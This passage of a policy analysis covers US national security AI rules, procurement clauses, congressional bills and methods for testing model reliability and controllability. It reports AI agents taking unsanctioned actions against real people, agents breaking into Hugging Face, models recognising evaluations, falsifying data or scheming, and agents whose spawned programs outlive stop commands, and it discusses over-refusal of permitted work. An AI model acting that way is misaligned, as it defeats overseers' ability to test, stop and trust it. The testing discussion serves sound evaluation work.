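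| Start of joint data and model exchanges | The same four officials | 3 October | Unconfirmed |
| Start of work on a reserve of outside AI experts | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | 3 October | Unconfirmed |
| Training curriculum | Director of National Intelligence and Defense Secretary | 3 October | Unconfirmed |
| Joint risk and assurance strategy, with baseline security practices | Director of National Intelligence, Defense Secretary and NSA director | 3 October, for White House review | Unconfirmed |
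| Standard TEVV methods | Defense Secretary, through the NSA director, and Director of National Intelligence | 3 October, for White House review | Unconfirmed |

The weapons directive is the easiest to track because the department normally publishes it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, described the update as still to come in late July, and argued that the push to put AI into weapons had exposed disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means. Until a new version appears, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) presumably still applies. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions, including those on remotely operated armed platforms, and sets guidelines to make failures rarer and less harmful.

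NSPM-11 will make changes to the directive more frequent. The department issued the original in 2012 and did not replace it until 2023. The Defense Secretary must now review it every year. Crowell & Moring thinks the update could radically change the American approach to AI in warfare, though that may prove an overstatement.

For several of the other tasks, the lack of a public announcement is weak evidence of delay. The test methods and the security strategy go to White House officials before publication, and the test methods need only be public "where appropriate", so officials could have met the October deadline without any outsider knowing. Other duties are very easy to meet. For example, the personnel director need only "initiate efforts to establish" the reserve of experts, and a single planning meeting might be enough to do that.

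The order of the deadlines is a more serious problem. The CNSS and OMB policy on AI in national security systems was due a month before the test methods and baseline security practices it would need. Each agency must bring its own rules into line once the new guidance is out, but NSPM-11 sets no date for that. If the central policy is late, the agencies' rules will be late too, and a developer negotiating a contract in the meantime has only the general wording of the pillars to go by.

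### NSPM-12 and the National Manager

A week after NSPM-11, Trump signed a second memorandum, NSPM-12, on the cybersecurity of national security systems. Edwards (2026), in *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*, reports that it re-establishes CNSS, the interagency committee that sets policy for these systems, and sets the committee's governance rules. The memorandum also designates the NSA director as National Manager for these systems.

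CNSS and the post of National Manager both existed before NSPM-12. The memorandum rescinds National Security Directive 42, which created the National Manager's role in 1990, and National Security Memorandum 8 of 2022, which let the National Manager issue binding cybersecurity directives to agencies that run national security systems. NSPM-11 gave CNSS its AI task a week before the president re-established the committee, which probably made little practical difference.

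Under NSPM-11, the NSA director uses his National Manager authorities to help write the baseline security practices and to start the data and model exchanges. He also has a large part in writing the test methods, but does so on the Defense Secretary's authority. The Director of National Intelligence shares all of this work, and White House officials review the practices and methods before publication. The NSA director is still influential, but his position is slightly awkward because the NSA uses frontier models itself and will help set the tests for products it wants.

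His authority as National Manager covers only national security systems. The law excludes routine administrative systems, such as those for payroll and personnel, from one of the main categories of these systems. Gemini could therefore come under one set of rules when an analyst uses it on a secret network and another when a clerk uses it for leave requests. To limit the difference, NSPM-11 directs CNSS and OMB to stay as close as is appropriate to M-25-21, OMB's guidance on AI for systems outside national security.

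### What happened to the 2024 rules

NSM-25's full title included "Fostering the Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence", according to AGORA's unofficial archive copy, *National Security Memorandum on AI*. The Biden administration published a companion framework with it. The framework banned certain uses, identified high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk, according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group.

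NSPM-11 has no such framework. Its nearest equivalent to the banned uses is the accountability pillar's ban on unlawful surveillance. An official can see in advance from a list of banned uses that a particular application is forbidden, but would need to ask a lawyer whether surveillance is unlawful, and the lawyer's answer may change when the law or its interpretation does. The pillar also uses the word "unauthorized", which could cover surveillance that breaks an agency's rules without breaking a statute.

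The presidential text also no longer contains the category of high-impact uses, the minimum practices, or any direct requirement for an inventory, which the 2024 framework had covered along with waivers. NSPM-11 has only one kind of waiver, which lets an agency keep a supplier. The Defense Department still reported 378 AI uses as of February 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office's October 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, but that total does not show how many of the uses put anyone's life or liberty at risk.

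Testing is still required, but responsibility for it has moved from NIST to defence and intelligence officials, who must write the methods. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the NSA, notes in his part of the Council on Foreign Relations assessment that the Biden administration also pressed for shared international norms. NSPM-11 has a narrower diplomatic requirement, a State Department strategy for working with allies on threats from foreign AI.

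The high-impact category could still return through the CNSS and OMB policy, which must include implementation and reporting requirements. M-25-21 has its own category of high-impact uses, with minimum practices, and CNSS could copy much of it or decide that little of it is "appropriate" for intelligence work. NSPM-11 cancels the guidance "associated" with NSM-25 without listing it, and directs agencies to update their own policies only after the new guidance appears. Some agency rules from the Biden years may therefore still be in use, even though the memorandum behind them is no longer in force.

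### Objections, and the administration's case

EPIC argues that NSPM-11 requires agencies to respect rights without explaining how, and that most of its content works against those rights. The first criticism is right about the published text, which requires no assessment, sets no threshold for extra review and names no official who must approve sensitive uses in advance. The second is less convincing, because faster buying and better testing do not in themselves threaten civil liberties, though they could if the missing safeguards are never added.

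EPIC also objects that the memorandum refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", when many legal protections extend to noncitizens in the United States. The memorandum separately requires agencies to respect the Constitution and act within the law, and a president cannot remove constitutional rights through the wording of a memorandum. But officials who read the phrase literally could give too little thought to a lawful permanent resident whose messages appear in the forty intercepts.

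Nguyen is much more favourable. He sees NSPM-11 as an attempt to manage dependence on technology that the government did not build and cannot easily give up, and he rejects the description of it as deregulation. In his reading, lucrative contracts and help with security give developers a reason to cooperate, while the threat of termination deters them from interfering with a deployed model. He calls the assurance standard "precise", which seems generous because the memorandum leaves the requirements to be written. He does warn, however, that a standard is only as good as the means of verifying it.

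His main criticism is that NSPM-11 leaves open who may decide which uses are permitted: the developer, the executive, the courts or Congress. He wants Congress to fund independent evaluation and to write the revised weapons rules, the assurance and accountability mechanisms and the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into defence and intelligence legislation. The fate of NSM-25 supports his case for legislation. Developers are supposed to design products around such rules, but NSM-25 lasted less than twenty months, and the next president could rescind NSPM-11 just as easily.

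Other outside reaction was warmer. In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, written on behalf of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Rocco welcomed the updated military policies and the recruitment of technical staff.

The administration had made its case on the day of signing, four days before EPIC and Nguyen published theirs. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* called NSM-25 outdated and blamed it for "ideological mandates" and dangerous dependence on single suppliers. The administration described civil liberties as non-negotiable and relied on the chain of command to protect them, because voters elect the president, and commanders and agency heads answer to him.

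Reliance on single suppliers is a real problem, but the cause given for it is doubtful. Anthropic had announced its models on classified networks before Biden signed NSM-25, and the Trump administration's GenAI.mil still offered only Gemini when the fact sheet appeared. The fact sheet does not specify the "ideological mandates". If the phrase means the framework's protections for rights, the administration and EPIC agree that NSPM-11 removed those protections but disagree about whether they were worth having.

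### The Defense Department's own rules

Until the government-wide documents are issued, the department's own rules matter more to a supplier. Some predate NSM-25 and did not depend on it. The department adopted its AI ethical principles in February 2020, and a 2022 plan for Responsible AI set out 64 pieces of work to put them into practice. According to GAO, the chief AI office writes guidance, and the armed services and defence agencies carry it out.

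Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy kept the term "Responsible AI" but changed its meaning. According to GAO, it now includes using models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military applications, and the strategy makes a model's objectivity a primary criterion for buying it. A usage policy that a developer once cited as evidence of responsibility would now count against that developer.

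The clearest common requirements so far cover a single activity, writing software with AI. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September. The instruction does several things that a shared standard would have to do, though it is not one of the NSPM-11 tasks. Staff may enter non-public department information only into department-approved AI tools that run on the department's systems. Suppliers must guarantee by contract that they will not share government data or prompts, or use them to train models outside the department, and must let officials audit and monitor use of the tool. Teams must record which models and versions they used, so that someone can later trace a fault to a particular release.

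The instruction treats code from an AI model as unverified, regardless of who supplied the model. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect safety or security, and the development team remains accountable for the result. These duties are far easier to check than "steerability", partly because software teams already had methods for reviewing code, while there is no equally settled method for reviewing a summary of intercepted messages.

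The department may also lack the people to write such rules for other uses. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were unfinished as of April 2026. In February, the Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. That reorganisation had moved the chief AI office from the deputy secretary's authority to that of Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

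Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that responsible AI should mean the same as operationally effective AI, because users learn from testing what a system can and cannot do. If he is right, the vacancies will hinder both the rapid adoption that Hegseth wants and the safeguards that EPIC wants. The department's working council on Responsible AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and four parts of the department told GAO that more collaboration could have eased problems they had in that period. The council has since resumed, but it has no charter setting its duties or how often it meets, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

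## Who should decide which uses are allowed?

The Defense Department currently decides for its own contracts, and its rule is that it may use a model for any lawful purpose. Its officials think elected leaders and the chain of command should make these choices within existing law. Anthropic holds that a developer may withhold its model from work that the model cannot do reliably or that the developer thinks is wrong. Several senators want Congress to set the limits by statute. The remaining option is for government and developers to negotiate a list and apply it to every supplier.

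### Any lawful use as a common rule

In his January AI strategy memo, Hegseth gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services (Department of War, 2026). The memo does not include that language or specify who decides whether a use is lawful.

The clause is short and, as a common rule, applies to every supplier, so an officer does not need to compare several usage policies before using a model for a task. It also stops developers from competing to offer the loosest terms, but only by making everyone's terms as loose as the law allows.

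The closest to a government-wide version was *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies. It would have given the government an "irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. It would also have barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's "discretionary policies".

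The next sentence of the draft weakened that ban by exempting suppliers from having to retrain a model or alter its weights. If training had led a model to refuse surveillance work, its supplier could therefore have breached the clause without being required to fix the model. The draft also let an agency and a supplier revise the licence for a particular order, so a company with enough bargaining power could have negotiated the ban away.

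Americans for Responsible Innovation expressed "grave concerns" about the draft's changes, including the irrevocable licence, in its *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026). Industry asked for more time, and GSA delayed adding the clause to its main supply contracts, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*. GSA issued a revised draft in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the revision drops the licence for any lawful purpose and limits the government to the purposes and scope of work in each contract.

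GSA took comments on the revision until 3 August and described it as a step before any formal rulemaking, so neither draft had bound anyone by then. For now, the any-lawful-use clause is one department's rule, though that department is these companies' largest defence customer.

### The case for the chain of command

Officials defend the clause on democratic grounds, arguing that commanders answer to an elected president and that Dario Amodei was not elected. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, notes in the Council on Foreign Relations assessment that experts from both parties have argued for this kind of human accountability for years. But he has doubts about the people at the top of the chain, because accountability works only if officials respect the checks on their power, and he thinks the White House has acted for eighteen months as if there were none.

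Wei and Shu (2026) make a more theoretical version of the case in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*. They argue that a supplier can influence military decisions without giving orders, because its refusals and usage terms affect which options reach the commander. An officer who approves every action may still be choosing only from options the supplier's model did not refuse to analyse. Wei and Shu propose putting the limits on use in a state-owned software layer and treating the models underneath as replaceable.

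Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Replacing a model would help only if another supplier's model did not refuse the same work. Their argument also supports Congress's authority to decide as much as the president's, because a legislature is part of the state too.

### What a developer knows, and what it may refuse

Anthropic claims that it knows its models well and that it should be free to decide which uses to allow. The first claim is strong, but it mainly supports requiring the developer to disclose what it knows. An aircraft maker, for example, tells the air force how much weight a wing can bear, and the air force decides what to load.

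A company needs no special expertise to refuse a sale, and even the department's supporters accept that a company may decline government work. Selling a model while prohibiting some uses is more difficult, because the agency may already have built its work around the model. An officer who discovers a restriction during a crisis has a much more serious complaint than one who read it before signing the contract.

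Developers' policies are also a weak protection for the public. Anthropic held out longer than any other company, but it still gave up most of its restrictions on defence customers during a few months of bargaining. The two restrictions it kept depended on its managers' willingness to lose the customer. Different managers, or the same ones in a worse year for revenue, might have given those up as well.

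### Bought data about Americans

An any-lawful-use clause settles less when the law is unclear. Suppose a defence intelligence office buys a year of phone-location records for everyone in an American city from a data broker, and asks a model to work out where each person sleeps, works and worships.

The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a suspect's long-term location history from a phone company. The Court did not decide whether officials may buy similar records on the open market. Executive Order 12333 governs what intelligence agencies may collect and keep about Americans, and the Defense Department applies it through Manual 5240.01. The manual treats information as publicly available if the public can buy it, which makes it easier to collect.

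Limiting the office to "lawful" uses therefore bars it from tapping the city's phones without legal authority, but it is less clear whether the office may analyse records it has bought. The office's own lawyers would be the first to decide that question, probably in secret, and the developer might never learn what they said.

These rules deal mainly with acquiring and keeping data, while a model makes data much easier to combine. One location record reveals little, but a year of them can suggest a person's religion, illnesses and politics, and a model could draw those inferences for a whole city at once. Amodei had this sort of gap in mind when he told the department that a promise to obey the law was a weak limit. The department can reasonably reply that analysts may need to buy data to find foreign agents, and that if the rules are too loose, Congress should tighten them for every agency.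 A supplier's usage policy protects Americans only from the agencies that use that supplier.

Some of the 2026 proposals would narrow the gap. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would restrict the department's use of AI to monitor people in the United States without an individualised legal basis, according to Congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026). The office would be unlikely to have such a basis for every resident of a city, so the bill would probably forbid the analysis, although it allows time-limited waivers.

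An amendment to the House defence bill posted by the House Rules Committee (2026) would help less. It lists domestic surveillance and profiling among the risks of AI, but only where they "implicate the Fourth Amendment or applicable Federal privacy law", and people disagree about whether using bought data does so.

### A thousand targets in a day

The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) points out that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. The directive covers weapon systems, so it may not cover a model that only ranks targets for an officer who approves each strike, because a person still selects each target. The law of armed conflict applies either way, and it requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, take precautions and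 avoid disproportionate harm.

Anthropic's exception for lethal autonomous warfare probably would not have covered this case either. Both sides could have signed a contract that allowed it, and the department already works this way. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that American forces selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times as many as they could have processed before Maven. In a June court filing, the department's chief AI officer swore that a version of Grok had contributed to Maven workflows used for strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

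A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If ten teams had worked in parallel around the clock, each would have had about 14 minutes per target. The total does not show how long anyone spent on each target, since planners may have studied many of them long before the war. But it suggests that "a human approved it" could mean anything from a careful review to a glance at a screen.

Officers may also trust the software too much. Just Security cites reporting that Israeli operators of a targeting system called Lavender often treated its recommendations as though people had made them. In early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow. That drop suggests that officers need to know when a system is likely to be wrong, although the tests came well before today's frontier models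 and are poor evidence of Maven's current accuracy.

Requiring uses to be "lawful" bars an officer from approving a strike he knows to be indiscriminate, but it sets no minimum time for review and does not specify what information he must see. Congress has not filled this gap, and none of the Senate bills that Just Security compares comprehensively defines meaningful human control. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would at least require a person to further review uncertain or anomalous outputs, and Senator Adam Schiff's would require operators to assess whether outputs comply with American and international law.

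The directive is also weaker than a statute because the department can change it. Hegseth's January memo created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that may waive any requirement not set by statute, which, read literally, includes Directive 3000.09. A developer that accepts any lawful use is therefore accepting limits that its customer can partly rewrite.

### Limits that should lapse and limits that should not

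People object to some uses because the model makes mistakes, and to others because they think the use would violate rights even if the model made none. Limits based on rights should therefore remain even if models improve enough that limits based on reliability could lapse.

Slotkin's bill includes a reliability limit. According to Just Security, the department would have to show that an AI system used in applying force makes no more errors than trained human operators. Maven would have failed on the early test figures. A successor that identified 90 percent of tanks would pass, at least in good weather, and there would no longer be a reason to keep it out of use.

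Surveillance is different because no test score could answer the privacy objection. Better accuracy would spare some people from mistaken suspicion, but a model that tracks everyone correctly intrudes on more lives than one that often loses track of people. The ban on nuclear use in Slotkin's bill is also meant to stay in place as models improve, although it has little to do with privacy. According to the Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), some decisions are too consequential for machines and must stay with people "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making".

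A standard should treat reliability limits and rights limits differently. For a reliability limit, it could specify the test, the conditions and the date of the next review. Without a pass mark, the limit might never be lifted, and if the developer assessed its own model, commercial pressure might lead it to lift the limit too soon. A rights limit needs a definition of the forbidden act and a way to detect breaches, but it should not have an expiry date tied to the next model.

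Developers have evidence about reliability that nobody else has, so officials should take their warnings seriously until someone can check them. But a developer's opinion about rights carries no more authority than any other citizen's. If a company presents a moral objection as a technical one, it will have to find a new argument when the model improves. If a government accepts only technical limits, improvements in the models may eventually remove them all.

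### What Congress has drafted

Every proposal in the table concerns the Defense Department. The bill descriptions come mainly from Just Security and Liang, with details from NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* and Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic's Pentagon Fallout*.

| Proposal | Main limits on use | Status |
|---|---|---|
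| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | No AI launch of nuclear weapons; limits on domestic monitoring and autonomous weapons | Introduced |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | No AI launch or targeting of nuclear weapons; no domestic surveillance of Americans; no deployment of most fully autonomous weapons | Introduced 2 June |
| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act (Schiff) | A human commander has the final say over autonomous weapons; limits on some nuclear uses and mass surveillance | Introduced 8 June |
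| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act (Kelly) | Commanders and operators keep "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force | Introduced; large parts now in the Senate defence bill |
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act (Coons and Reed) | Amount of human judgment depends on the risk to life | Introduced 8 June; main basis of the Senate defence bill's AI rules |
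| Fiscal 2027 defence authorization bill, Senate version | No AI decision to launch nuclear weapons; human judgment over lethal force; limits on domestic tracking and profiling | Committee approved it in June; blocked in July |
| Fiscal 2027 defence authorization bill, House version | Tells the department to update its own policy | House passed it in July |

The annual defence authorization bill matters most because Congress passes one every year, while a stand-alone bill can easily fail in committee. The Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted AI rules written by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Even with these rules, Liang reports, the committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

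The Senate text is hard to judge on surveillance. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes a ban on using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, which sounds stricter than anything Anthropic asked for. Liang finds the text less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. Both accounts may be right, because a broad ban with few definitions would leave the department's lawyers to decide what counts as profiling.

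The House version gives the Pentagon much more freedom, requiring an updated policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems but leaving most of the content to the department. Americans for Responsible Innovation criticises the House version for failing to strengthen human control in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*. The House passed its version on a mostly party-line vote, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026).

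Democrats blocked the Senate bill in protest at the war with Iran, not because of AI, as War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* explains. In mid-November Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final version, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain. Democrats wrote most of the AI bills and will control both chambers in the next Congress, so they may have little reason to accept the weaker House language now, although waiting would leave the present rules in place for longer.

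A statute would have an advantage over a new usage policy because it would change what "lawful" means. If Congress banned profiling Americans using bought data, every contract with an any-lawful-use clause would exclude the practice without renegotiation. The department's preferred clause and the senators' preferred limits are therefore compatible, and a developer could accept the clause while lobbying for the limits.

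However, the bills in the table would bind the NSA but not the CIA or the FBI. A statute also depends on officials obeying it. War on the Rocks reports that the administration has denied that Congress may limit its power in some areas, and has refused outright to follow some of Congress's directions. If officials disobeyed the statute, Congress would have to use its control over funding, its oversight powers or even impeachment, though it could do less about a breach of Anthropic's usage policy.

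### The same terms for every developer

OpenAI asked the government to offer every lab the terms OpenAI had negotiated, which its competitors had no part in writing. A jointly negotiated list would instead require the government and several developers to agree in advance on permitted and forbidden uses. The government would probably have to convene the talks, because competitors who agree among themselves on what they will refuse to sell may break antitrust law.

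GSA's clause is the closest thing so far to a trial of this approach. The agency published a common term, heard objections and scheduled a public listening session for July on the revision. Companies and officials agreed that a licence for every lawful purpose was too broad, but not on what should replace it. Permitted uses were left to be decided in each contract.

A single list of permitted uses could also treat developers unfairly if their models differ. One model might identify vehicles well enough to help with targeting while another did not, and a list that allowed or barred both would be wrong for one of them. A better list would set a test for each use and allow any model that passed it under specified conditions. Every developer would then face the same requirement, and a weaker model would be excluded until it improved.

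Test results cannot show whether domestic surveillance should be allowed. A ban negotiated between the government and developers would be fragile, because they could agree to remove it without asking the people it protects. Congress will have to write the ban into law if it is to protect Americans whichever model an agency buys.

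## How can a model's reliability and predictability be tested?

A standard that lets an agency use any model that passes a test needs numerical criteria for passing. NSPM-11 requires models to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but these terms are not themselves quantities. Defence and intelligence officials had until October to turn them into methods for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the work of establishing that a system does what it should under stated conditions.

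### Four words, six measurements

Six rates would cover most of what the four words mean. The table applies them to the analyst who wants a summary of forty intercepted messages, but the model can now also search files and use other software.

| Term | What to measure | For the analyst's task |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Task error rate | Share of summaries that leave out a named person or add a claim the messages do not support |
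| Reliable | Unwarranted refusals | Share of permitted requests that the model declines or only half answers |
| Robust | Change in error under unfamiliar inputs | Error rate on slang, code words and damaged text, minus the rate on ordinary messages |
| Steerable | Obedience to mission instructions | Share of summaries that follow the agency's rules on length, sourcing and privacy |
| Controllable | Actions outside the authorized scope | Share of runs in which the model opens a file or contacts a system that nobody cleared |
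| Controllable | Success of shutdown | Share of stop commands that end all activity within a set time |

An error rate has to separate serious mistakes from trivial ones. A rate that counted a summary with a misspelled village name the same as one that omitted a bomb threat would be no use to a commander. Someone must also decide before the test what a correct summary contains. That is easy for names, but two experienced analysts may disagree about which of the forty messages matters most.

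When testers measure robustness, they should publish a model's error rates on ordinary and degraded inputs, as well as the difference between them. Suppose model A makes errors on 1% of ordinary messages and 4% of garbled ones, while model B makes errors on 6% and 7%. B is more robust because its error rate changes less, but A makes fewer errors on both kinds of message.

Developers also measure refusals, but mostly of requests they want the model to refuse. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model from September, refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An agency also needs to know the share of permitted requests that a model refuses, because stricter safeguards can block legitimate work. OpenAI itself warned that the newer model's safeguards may constrain some security testing, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2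 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). Safeguards caused a worse problem in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), Hugging Face ran into the guardrails on American models and then analysed the attack with a Chinese one.

Steerability is harder to measure than the table suggests. NSPM-11 defines it in terms of a system's internal behaviour, but a tester who counts obeyed instructions sees only the output. A model might obey every test instruction because none conflicts with its training, then disobey one that does. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025) gives the example of intelligence gathering, which could conflict with a developer's instruction to protect privacy. Testers should therefore include lawful instructions that are likely to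 conflict with the developer's rules.

Shutdown is easy to test on a chatbot, which stops when it finishes its answer. An agent in the middle of a long task may have started other programs that keep running after it is told to stop. A tester could send the stop command at random moments and check whether the agent or any program it started is still running.

None of the six rates fully measures predictability. A model that omits the eleventh name from every list is predictable but unreliable, and an agency can work around that fault once it knows about it. Most chat models vary their wording when someone repeats a request. Testers could submit the same forty messages fifty times and count how often the summaries name the same people, which would measure consistency without requiring agreement on the ideal summary.

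### Testing before use and in use

The Defense Department already divides testing into two stages. In developmental testing, engineers look for faults in a controlled environment where they can safely provoke them. Operational testing puts the system in realistic conditions with the kind of people who will use it.

For the analyst's tool, developmental testers could write artificial intercepts with known contents and run thousands of them through the model overnight. Operational testers would watch analysts use the tool near the end of a shift, with slow connections and badly translated messages. They might find that the summaries are accurate but that analysts stop opening the originals, a problem that no automated test of the model would reveal.

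Much of the developmental testing would be the same for every agency, so a common test report could save them from repeating it. The report would give the counts behind each rate and identify the exact model version, the safeguards in force, the standing instructions and the tools the model could use. An agency considering the model would read the report, test the model for its own mission and add its results. This is close to the Belfer Center's idea of letting one office reuse another's tests.

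The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use changes its measured capability, so two offices with different limits could get different results from the same model. Scoring rules can have an even larger effect. When METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could handle, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating.

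METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its account before publication. A buyer should know that the seller had this power over the text, even though it does not make the results wrong. A common report should state who paid for the test, who had access to the model and who could change the wording.

### Three thousand clean trials

An agency might accept the summariser only if it makes a serious error less than once in 1,000 uses. If testers run it many times and see no serious errors, they still need to know whether they have run enough trials to accept it.

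If a model's true failure rate is *p*, its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, this chance falls below 5% when *n* reaches 2,995, and it is lower still for higher failure rates. Testers who see 2,995 trials without a failure can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

Testers can estimate the number of trials they need by dividing 3 by the failure rate that the agency can tolerate. That gives about 300 trials for a rate of 1 in 100 and about 30,000 for 1 in 10,000. These figures hold only if no trial fails. If one serious error turned up, the testers would need about 4,740 trials in total instead of 3,000, with no further errors, to make the same claim about a rate of 1 in 1,000.

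Whether a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on the task. James Mazol estimates that about half a million people use GenAI.mil nearly every day. If each made one request a day, that rate would produce about 500 failures daily, which would be a nuisance if they were in leave requests but very serious if they were in lists of targets.

Scoring the trials also takes time. An expert who spent ten minutes on each summary would need 500 hours to check 3,000. A second model could do the scoring, but it also makes mistakes, and if it missed half of the serious errors, the agency would need about 6,000 trials instead of 3,000. AISI has published a statistical method for assessing these automated graders and a tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough.

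Published tests of frontier models are often far smaller. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* describes an AISI exercise in which models had to break into a simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. By the same calculation, 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 22%. AISI wanted to know whether the models could do it at all, but a perfect score on a dozen runs gives little assurance to an agency that needs a model to succeed almost every time.

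### When 3,000 trials are worth fewer

The calculation assumes that trials are independent, but testers who are short of material may reuse it. If they write 30 versions of each of 100 sets of messages, they have 3,000 trials, but a model that handles one version of a set correctly will probably handle the other 29 correctly too.

A standard approximation divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of versions of each set and *ρ* is the correlation between their results, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (all succeed or fail together). With 30 versions and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 trials are equivalent to about 194 independent ones. The testers could then claim only that the failure rate is below about 1.5%, about fifteen times the limit they wanted to show.

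Failures also cluster. During a routine cyber evaluation this summer, AI agents took actions that AISI had not sanctioned against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 out-of-scope actions, but they occurred in only 10 of 122 runs. Failures can look more or less frequent depending on whether a report counts actions or runs, so a standard has to specify the unit. Clustering also matters after deployment. Unlike human analysts, who make different mistakes, every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, so one unfamiliar phrase could produce the same error in many offices at once.

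Test results also apply only to conditions like those of the test. In AISI's network exercise, the researchers had cut off the internet, and a configuration error started the models further inside the system than intended. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect how the models perform with cyber safeguards engaged, because these were disabled. Updating a model also changes the conditions.

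Military use poses a further problem because an enemy can choose the inputs. A model that fails on one message in 1,000 has a low error rate when messages arrive at random, but an adversary who discovers which kind of message causes the failure can send only that kind. An agency can use random trials to measure reliability in ordinary use, but it also needs people who try to break the system to learn how it performs under attack.

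### Models that can tell it is a test

More trials cannot help if a model behaves differently during testing than in the field. It might pass 3,000 trials without a failure and then fail in one of every 20 uses in the field, and the test results would not reveal the difference.

Evidence for this concern is growing. In April, AISI ran an ordinary open-source agent in a sealed environment, and the agent identified AISI by name and worked out who one of its operators was. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. The blogger thezvi, who quotes the documentation at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, concludes that future versions will always be aware of tests unless OpenAI changes course. That goes beyond the evidence, but it is a sensible assumption for someone designing a military test.

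Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, found that Astra falsified data much less often than Sol did. Astra was also much more likely to note in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. These two rates alone don't show whether Astra is more honest than Sol in general or only when it recognises a test.

Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Operational testing helps, because real work is less likely to look like a test. Agencies would also have to keep measuring errors after deployment and treat laboratory figures as provisional.

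### Apollo Research's proposal

Testers who rely on ordinary error rates assume that failures are accidental. Pistillo and Stix, who wrote their proposal for Apollo, are more worried about scheming, in which a model pursues goals that its developer or user did not intend and hides that it is doing so. They acknowledge that scheming in current models may pose no imminent danger. Researchers had seen it in controlled experiments, but mostly when the model was given a conflicting goal. The evidence from experiments without such a goal was only preliminary.

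Pistillo and Stix want agencies to run two sets of tests. Scheming evaluations would check whether a model deceives its users, underperforms on purpose or works against supervision. Control evaluations would check whether the safeguards around the model, which they compare to a reserve parachute, could still prevent serious harm if the other tests had missed something.

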